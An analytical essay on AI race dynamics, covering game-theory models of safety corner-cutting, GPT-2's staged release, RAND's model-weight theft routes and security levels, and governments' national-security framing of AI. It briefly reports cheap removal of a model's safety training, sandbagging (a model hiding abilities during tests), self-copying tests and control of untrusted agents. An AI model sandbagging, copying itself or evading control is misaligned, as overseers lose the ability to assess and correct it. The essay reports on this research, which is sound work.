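In the early models of an AI race, the reward for winning was taken as given. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked why commercial pressure wouldn't keep AI companies careful. In most industries this pressure helps a good deal, because customers avoid dangerous products and courts make negligent firms pay. Askell and her coauthors thought it would be weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company could pay.

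Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this mainly to regulation and liability, which hold every company to a minimum standard.

Without a minimum safety standard, each company may prefer to cut corners even though all of them would be better off if none did. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 4. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, caution has an expected value of 3*p*, while carelessness has an expected value of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is higher whatever the value of *p*.

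If a fine reduces the reward for being careless alone from 4 to 2, carelessness is worth *p* + 1, and caution is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. The fine doesn't guarantee caution, but the better choice now depends on how likely the other side is to be cautious.

The other ways to change the result are to increase the benefit to companies when all of them are careful, reduce the loss to a company that is careful alone, make the outcome worse when all of them are careless, or give them better reasons to trust each other. OpenAI had already offered one such reason in its 2018 charter, which commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it.

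Companies seem to keep their promises better when a government backs them. The American nuclear power industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, possibly because a federal regulator can back it with penalties.

The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not. Later entrants can learn from a pioneer's mistakes and copy its research cheaply. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time, so they were describing pressures on their own employer.

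### When regulation helps and when it gets in the way

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that race through many rounds and tend to imitate whoever does best. A careless team moves *v* times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains.

When the big prize is close, two careless teams share it just as two careful teams would, but they reach it *v* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Two teams are therefore better off if both are careful when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*. But a careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads by imitation as long as *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*v*).

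If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, safety rules only cost teams money. Between the thresholds, teams take risks that leave them all worse off, and regulation helps. Above 78%, they tend to be careful without regulation. With more than two teams, the range in which regulation helps extends higher, because at least one team is more likely to be reckless.

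When the prize is far away and income from each round matters more, teams can be too careful by the model's standard, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks.

The 33% threshold depends on whose losses count, and the model includes only benefits and losses to the racing teams. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the damage among all the racers, which left the thresholds for the short race unchanged, but that version still excludes bystanders. If an accident at one lab could hurt millions of people outside the industry, rules would be worthwhile at a much lower level of risk.

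Later papers looked at how to punish carelessness without stifling low-risk work. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) found that strong penalties could discourage risks worth taking. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that punishing only teams that volunteered a safety promise and then broke it could avoid this. A company's safety framework is roughly this kind of promise, but the result depends on somebody being able and willing to impose the punishment.

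### When safer technology leads to bigger risks

A driver with better brakes may drive faster, an effect known as risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, applies this idea to rival states. In its model, each state can use a new technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version offers a better chance of winning but also a higher chance of a disaster that hurts both sides.

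A state could have a choice between a modest AI system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a powerful one with a 20% chance, and pick the modest one. If researchers then halve the powerful system's risk, the state may decide that a 10% risk is worth taking and switch. The chance of disaster would double, even though the research made the powerful system safer. If the researchers had instead cut the risk to 2%, the switch would have made everyone safer.

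The effect depends on states holding back from a more powerful, riskier version that better safety could lead them to use. States already using their most powerful version can't switch to a riskier one, so safety improvements make them safer. Bitter enemies are more likely to be in this position. Sharing safety methods could therefore do more good between hostile governments than between cautious ones, provided both sides would have gone ahead without them. The effect also gives some reason to finish a safety method before sharing it.

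Stafford and colleagues also reached a different conclusion about leads. In the 2016 model a bigger gap never makes the leader less careful. In theirs, a state that is behind but still has a real chance may gamble on technology it barely understands, if it badly fears losing. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can compete without gambling. It is also low if the state is so far behind that it gives up. (Players who lagged took more risks in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, too.)

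For a government, guarding AI models well enough to keep a hostile rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than letting it draw level or leaving it far behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) instead considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for coming first is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

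### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019, while these theories were taking shape, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but did not release the full version. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word by training on the text of 8 million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company released a much smaller version and called its decision to withhold the full one an experiment.

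OpenAI admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving outsiders the evidence to assess them.

In May OpenAI replaced the refusal with a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and use what it learned from each to decide about the next.

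| Month in 2019 | Version released, in parameters (the model's learned numbers) |
| --- | --- |
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Later that month, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy, ending OpenAI's head start after about six months.

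Hugging Face also decided against releasing its large model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of a similar system, GROVER. This was voluntary cooperation of the kind Askell and colleagues had in mind, and Askell and Brundage had both worked on OpenAI's May update. But it was an easy test of cooperation, because OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2 and lost little by waiting nine months. Even so, one defector was enough to make the full model available.

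### What the delay taught OpenAI about misuse

In a survey by researchers at Cornell, one of OpenAI's partners, 72% of people in one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. People had first selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist probably would. In further tests, the full model scored only slightly higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter version (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72), which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

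Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI didn't consider good enough to use alone. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human writing would raise 10,000 false alarms for every million posts people wrote.

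OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model. This was more likely because GPT-2 was too unreliable to be much use to spammers than because the delay prevented misuse, since other full-size models had been available since August. The staged release was more useful for research than for restricting access. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the stages and the research partnerships worth repeating.

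### From downloads to an interface

Once people have downloaded a model in a staged release, its developer can't monitor what they do with it or take it back. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, and in June 2020 began offering access through an application programming interface (API), which let other programs use the model.

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release. Selling access would help pay for its research, smaller companies couldn't afford to run such large models themselves, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. For example, it could cut off customers who used the system for harassment, spam or radicalisation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’*.

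Commercial and safety motives both favored this choice, so we can infer little from it about which mattered more. GPT-3 was also too large for graduates to copy with borrowed computing time, as two had done with GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Shevlane calls this kind of barrier a "compute moat" in *Artefacts of Intelligence*.

An API also let OpenAI change the rules after release, which it couldn't do with GPT-2. As long as nobody stole the weights, it could add a filter or block a customer without asking anyone to replace the model on their own machine.

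## Model theft becomes a safety concern, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online, and Meta could not recall them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

Removing a copied model's safety training can also be cheap. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in a February 2024 talk that its researchers had removed it from Llama 2, a later Meta model, for a few hundred dollars (Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). Ladish also pointed out that anyone willing to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it. A thief under pressure to catch up would probably skip the testing the original developer had planned.

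Protecting weights became part of safety policy with the first safety frameworks, which Anthropic published in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Both companies promised stronger security as models became more dangerous. METR later compared companies' policies and found that 11 covered security for model weights, while only 9 included thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But the early frameworks had no concrete plans for preventing theft. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the problem, was thinking mainly of future models and thought they could plausibly matter for national security within two years.

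### RAND's attack routes and security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND tried to supply the missing detail. Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- using stolen or guessed passwords
- breaking the system that controls access
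- going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation (training a copycat model on the original's answers)
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no outside connection
- physical entry, up to an armed break-in
- tampering with suppliers' products
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

Attackers had already used most of these methods against real targets. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible for states but not for criminals.

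To turn the list into a scale, the team sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. For each group and attack method, experts then scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. The team put each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

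| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Sample measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, a log of who accessed what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
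| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights even while chips are using them, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. Even if a company encrypts its model weights well, a bribed employee could leak them.

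The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that made the theft a priority. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. Limits on outgoing data, of the kind Anthropic installed a year later, were also disputed. Some experts considered them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

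In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It said the necessary measures might take "significant time (e.g., five years)", though the five-year figure is closer to an illustration than a forecast. It also identified eight urgent steps, such as keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems. Most were feasible within about a year, but the labs had not fully implemented them.

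Two years later, RAND was also more optimistic about SL5, at least for running finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says developers could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for this purpose. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and strict entry controls, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab that serves millions of customers and changes its models every week would find it much harder to work under these restrictions.

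### Where the labs stand

In early 2024 Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. Google later wrote in the model card (a published description of a model) for Gemini 2.5 that it had "been aligned with RAND SL2", according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). Anthropic's May 2025 security standard was designed to stop most attackers, but not the most capable states. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

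The ratings are hard to compare, so they are only weak evidence of slow progress. Google described its own security, while outsiders made the other two estimates. RAND also did not design its levels as a compliance standard, so a company can say it is aligned with SL2 without passing an audit.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address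 security*).

A rating may also miss the models most worth stealing. A new model typically spends months inside the company before release. Delaney and Acharya argue that a thief who wants to reach the frontier, rather than just follow it, has to take one of these internal models. Developers are still modifying them, which probably makes them harder to secure than a finished product.

Ladish thinks the labs have commercial reasons to reach SL3 and possibly SL4, but not SL5. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a company that paid for it at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Delaney and Acharya add that some security work, such as fixing bugs in free software that every lab uses, helps competitors as much as the company that does it. Each lab therefore has a reason to wait for another to do it.

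### Why a stolen model could leave no time for caution

The best-known argument that model theft endangers safety comes from *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AGI around 2027, followed by an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems do AI research and rapidly build far stronger successors. He most feared that someone would steal a model capable of this research just before the explosion began.

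In that scenario, China copies the weights, starts its own intelligence explosion and wipes out the American lead, even if it had been far behind. Because a few months' advantage could be militarily decisive, the Chinese government might skip every precaution. The United States would then have to hurry as well, and even if it won narrowly, it would have taken enormous risks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. A developer with the longer lead could spend an extra six months on alignment research during the explosion.

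Aschenbrenner thought research secrets needed protection even sooner than model weights, because labs were already developing the methods that AGI would use. He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten times larger. He also thought labs could keep them, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

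Critics object that strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States would keep its lead if its labs worked at 90% of their speed, but not if thieves took everything. A single lab could still lose customers if it slowed by 10% and its American competitors didn't. Aschenbrenner concluded that only the government could organise protection against a determined state.

Part of the argument depended on Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that American labs would be years ahead if they protected their secrets, and that otherwise key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. By October 2026 the American lead in AI research was only a few months, according to *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026). We would expect a lead that small if the secrets had leaked, but published research, distillation and good work by Chinese labs could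 also explain it.

Parrack also gives a reason to doubt that theft would erase the whole lead. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and stealing a model would not change that. With the same model but far fewer chips, China could run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. Aschenbrenner had anticipated a similar objection, and answered that China might build data centres and power plants faster than the United States could. His argument therefore holds only if China both steals a model and builds that quickly, or steals one so late that even a small number of chips would be enough.

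### Why better protection could encourage racing

Good security also gives both sides more reason to hurry, because it lets the winner keep its lead. If spies can copy the winner's model within weeks, the lead is brief and winning is worth less.

In the 2016 race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Better security protects the lead, which makes the leader safer, as Aschenbrenner argued. But it also raises enmity, because losing to a rival is worse when the loser can no longer catch up by stealing the winner's work. The leader becomes more careful only if its lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity.

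### Illustrative example: whether to pause for six months

In a hypothetical example, a developer is 12 months ahead of its only rival. The rival's spies either steal everything, which wipes out the lead, or get nothing. The expected lead is 12 months multiplied by the chance that they fail. If the chance of theft is 80%, the expected lead is 2.4 months. If security cuts that chance to 20%, the expected lead rises to 9.6 months.

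The developer is considering a six-month pause for testing. It values winning at 100 points and the pause at 25, because the pause makes a disaster less likely. It doesn't know whether the theft has already happened. This is realistic because, according to Ladish, victims never detect most attacks by states.

If the spies have failed, the developer can pause and still finish first. If they have succeeded, the two sides are level, so the developer has an even chance of winning if it keeps going but loses if it pauses. The expected loss from pausing is therefore the chance of theft multiplied by half the value of winning.

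With an 80% chance of theft, the developer would lose 40 points by pausing, so it keeps going. With a 20% chance, it would lose only 10 points, so it pauses. Aschenbrenner's argument holds in this example because better security reduces the loss from pausing enough for the developer to accept it.

Now suppose the prize also depends on security. Winning is worth 500 points if the finished model stays secret and nothing if spies later steal it, and this theft is as likely as the earlier one. The expected prize is then 100 points with poor security and 400 with good security.

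| | 80% chance of theft | 20% chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected lead | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |
| Cost of pausing if winning is always worth 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Value of winning if a later theft would cancel it | 100 | 400 |
| Cost of pausing with that prize | 40 | 40 |

The two effects cancel exactly, so the developer has no more reason to pause than before. Moderate security is even worse, since a 50% chance of theft increases the loss from pausing to 62.5 points. The chance of theft has to fall below about 11% before the pause is worth 25 points to the developer.

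The result holds only if the value of testing stays the same while the prize grows. But a disaster could destroy the prize too, so a developer with more to lose has more reason to test. If the value of testing also rose fourfold, to 100 points, the developer would pause when the chance of theft was 20%.

The rival also has more reason to hurry. Its expected loss from finishing second has risen from 100 points to 400, so it would be willing to spend up to four times as much to avoid it. If the extra spending halves the gap to six months, the leader's expected lead with good security is 4.8 months. That is still twice what it was with poor security. But even without a theft, a six-month pause would now use up the whole gap, though the leader could still take a shorter one.

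Which version is more realistic probably depends on who is racing. A company can earn a great deal by being first even if a foreign government copies its model, because few American banks would buy a stolen copy. For companies, then, the reward for being first depends only slightly on protection from foreign spies, and better security should make caution easier. But a government seeking a military advantage loses much of it when a rival copies the model. Aschenbrenner was writing mainly about rivalry between governments, where the objection is strongest.

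### Brundage's case for protecting the weights

Both arguments assume that good protection is possible and worth the drawbacks. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 OpenAI paper on cooperation, calls people who doubt this "security doomers". They think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile (Brundage, *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*).

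Brundage, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, accepts much of the doomers' case. In his view, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company acting alone therefore could not sustain security measures that halved the speed of research or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Employees also take secrets with them when they change jobs, and requiring security clearances would exclude the many foreign citizens American labs depend on.

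The size of the slowdown matters a great deal when leads are this short. A company three months ahead of a rival working at full speed would keep its lead for two and a half years if security slowed it by 10%, but for only six months if security slowed it by 50%.

Brundage answers the doomers by proposing that labs protect less. He doubts that labs can realistically guard most of their research secrets, which leak too easily. Weights are more practical to protect because customers and most researchers only need a model's answers, so almost nobody has to handle the weights directly. A lab could keep its most sensitive weights in something like a deep vault, where only approved kinds of data could pass through the cables and several people would have to agree before any weights left the building.

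Brundage compares this with protecting the private keys that secure the web. Some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people use the systems that depend on them. The comparison is encouraging but understates the difficulty, because a key is tiny and does one simple job, while a frontier model runs on thousands of chips and its developers keep changing it. Brundage accepts that the technology for encrypting weights in use was not ready for models of that size. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing it, which would also reduce the disadvantage to any company that acts first.

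Brundage and Aschenbrenner disagree most about research secrets. The later RAND report on the subject, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, partly supports each of them. The experts RAND consulted thought that even weak attackers had a good chance of getting secrets through people. But the report also describes worthwhile protections at every security level, and the basic ones add little to a lab's work. The hardest trade-offs come at the top two levels, where guarding secrets restricts daily work more than guarding weights does.

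If Brundage is right, security can only partly protect a lead. A rival that learns the methods can train its own model if it has enough chips. Guarding the weights would force the rival to spend time and money on that training, which might preserve a lead of some months but probably not the one to two years Aschenbrenner hoped for.

### Which of these claims evidence can test

The length of a lead is fairly easy to estimate, because anyone can run the same tests on competing models. But these estimates cover only released models, so a lab with a much stronger model in-house could be further ahead than it appears.

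Labs could also measure how much time and money security takes. A company that restricts access to its weights can compare how long experiments take before and after the change. Outsiders mostly have guesses and hypothetical figures, such as Ladish's third of the budget, Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown and Brundage's 50%. Published measurements would help a great deal, since the choice between guarding only weights and guarding secrets too depends largely on how much time and money each would take.

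The chance of theft is harder to measure. Hired attackers can show that a system is weak, and *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) treats a start-up's break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 as evidence that a state could do much worse. That seems plausible, but the start-up took over two employees' accounts, which is not the same as copying the weights. A year without reported thefts is little evidence that the labs are secure, because the most capable attackers often stay hidden for years.

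Outsiders can tell that a developer is using its lead to be cautious when the developer announces it. Anthropic's six-week delay is one example, although part of that time is going into security itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) called for slowing down and also insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A company can hold both views, so a single delay doesn't show whether better security would lead to longer ones.

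The claim that security encourages racing is the hardest to check. It depends on what rivals believe about their chances of stealing a model, and governments don't publish such beliefs. If China spent more on AI after American labs improved their security, the reason might be the improved security, stronger American models or tighter limits on chips.

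## Governments recast AI safety as national security, 2025

In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of the government institutes that test frontier models. Each country had announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Neither institute could block a release, and both relied on companies' goodwill for early access to models. On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's institute the AI Security Institute. In June the Trump administration turned its American counterpart into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race".

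### Britain narrows the remit and expands the work

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the renamed British institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the interior ministry, and closer ties to the defence ministry's laboratory.

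Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the staff had always worked on. That is mostly right. At the launch in 2023 the government had promised to "explore all the risks", including social harms, as eWeek pointed out. But none of the titles on the institute's blog from the year before the change mentions bias, so the government seems to have given up a promise more than any existing work. Some work on social effects grew. In 2025 the institute published a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, and another on whether chatbots misinform voters.

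The institute did much more work on misaligned models after the renaming than before, although the press release did not mention them. Kyle's statement did keep them in scope. In August 2024 the institute had announced plans for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) covering loss of control. In the year after the renaming it published a test of whether models can copy themselves, several studies of how to control AI agents that are not fully trusted, and an examination of Claude models for misalignment. It also tested methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had £27 million and was funding 60 outside projects.

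*Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) give figures for the periods before and after the change.

| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models tested | 16 in the first year | More than 30 in total by December 2025 |
| Technical staff | More than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 |
| Blog posts in the year before and the year after | About 25 | About 33 |

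The institute tested more than 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year, so the annual number barely changed, but it ran more kinds of test on each one. Some of the hiring may have come before February 2025, and blog posts are a crude measure, since a post can announce a conference or report a year's research. Still, these figures are hard to read as a cut.

In October 2026, the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a package of about £600 million, and the largest share went to defence against biological threats (Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026)). By then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing, so the institute's new name explains at most part of the funding. It probably helped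 that ministers could present the institute as part of national defence when deciding what to fund.

The institute has also kept warning about loss of control. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026, it wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

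The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the UK institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. The UK institute's blog shows little evidence of this, although military work would be unlikely to appear there. Ilott and Leung had already written in 2024 that the institute couldn't publish all its results because many contained sensitive material.

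The institute's powers have changed less than its budget. In 2024 the government planned to give it a basis in law, but in November 2026 Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute does get early access to some models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it had been among a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But access doesn't determine what a company does next. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and called for mandatory vetting (Hansard).

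### The American institute gets a new job

In the United States, the change began in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety reporting. The institute's director left in February. The administration also set out to dismiss all federal employees still on probation. That group included most of the government's AI staff, some of whom worked on safety, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

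When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI in June, he complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but the new centre's mandate was also largely about national security. It was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to examine rivals' models for backdoors and covert influence, and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

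The published tests changed accordingly. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's best-known reports since then compare Chinese models with American ones. In July 2026, for example, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. CAISI also kept testing American models. In September 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computers ChatGPT Agent was using, and in 2026 CAISI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.

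Testing Chinese models is useful safety work because anyone can download many of them, and Americans use them. American companies also benefit when a government body reports that their competitors are behind. That benefit is a reason to check the methods behind these reports, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

Funding is harder to compare for the American institute than for the British one. Congress provided up to about $10 million for the American institute in 2024, while Britain had started its institute's predecessor with £100 million. But CAISI can borrow staff and laboratories from the much larger standards agency it belongs to, so its own small budget understates what it can do. The change in the American institute's focus is therefore clearer than any change in its size.

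The Action Plan is also more mixed than its title suggests. It told officials to remove barriers to AI development and to take references to misinformation, diversity and climate change out of the government's guidance on AI risk. But it also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for CAISI to assess frontier models for national security risks. An order on military AI from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shows more clearly how race language can affect safety, because Hegseth treated speed and alignment as a trade-off and chose speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

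Even the international group of safety institutes changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes neither "safety" nor "security".

### Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by sabotage

Governments that see AI as a matter of national security may treat a rival's AI project as they would a weapons programme. In November 2024 a commission set up by Congress to study China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argued that such a project would provoke China into sabotaging it. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

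They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works like this:

1. Each government watches the other's largest AI projects through spies, satellites and hacking.
2. One of the projects begins to look as if it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its owner might then dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it.
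3. The other government sabotages the project quietly, for instance by having an insider spoil a training run.
4. If that isn't enough, it attacks the data centre or its power supply with malware, and as a last resort with missiles.
5. Because each side expects this response, neither makes a bid for dominance in the first place.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this standoff already existed, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They wanted governments to make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and agreeing to inspections. They also wanted chips and model weights kept away from terrorists and more chip factories built in the United States.

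The plan's appeal for safety is that a developer expecting sabotage if it pulled too far ahead would gain little by rushing, and so would have less reason to cut its testing short. Aschenbrenner had wanted the United States to build a long lead and use part of it for safety work, whereas under this plan fear of attack would slow both sides.

Whether the threat is believable depends on when a government would carry it out. Suppose the government would lose 100 points if its rival became dominant. Sabotage works half the time, and there is a 5% chance that it starts a war in which the government loses 400 points. The expected loss from war is then 20 points. The expected benefit of sabotage is 50 points multiplied by the chance that the rival's project would otherwise succeed, so sabotage is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. A rival could make a lot of progress before anyone thought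 its chances were that good, and by then it might have copied its best model to several other sites.

The 40% is also a belief, and beliefs about AI are easy to get wrong. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Leaders act on what they think a rival's AI can do, so a government might attack a project that would never have given anyone dominance.

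Mueller lists three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protecting the sites, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival or rewarding it for restraint. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent to covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. Protection works, but it undermines the plan of Hendrycks and his co-authors, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. The security measures RAND recommends for model weights, such as isolated networks and strict checks on staff, would keep out saboteurs as well as thieves. If a government hides its projects to protect them, outside researchers can't examine them.

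The stakes may also be lower than the plan assumes. James Fearon, another political scientist in the collection, doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around and disconnect them from networks. If Fearon is right, either country could still deter an invasion after losing the race, so both have much less reason to bomb a data centre. Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Safeguards and good protection of weights help against that danger, unlike threats against another government.

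Inspections would also be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in the same collection that civilian and military AI often do identical things, so an inspector would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading governments and companies form a cartel with common standards that make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and rich markets.

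The contributors disagree about whether slowing down is desirable. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals have. She argues that a faster and more open race could shorten this period, while successful sabotage would prolong the uncertainty and add a reason for mistrust. Brundage, who argued elsewhere for protecting weights, answers that speed is the danger because companies and countries are already cutting corners to keep up. Brundage seems to have the better case, since Kreps's argument requires the race to be both fast and open, and rivals in a hurry usually have more to hide.

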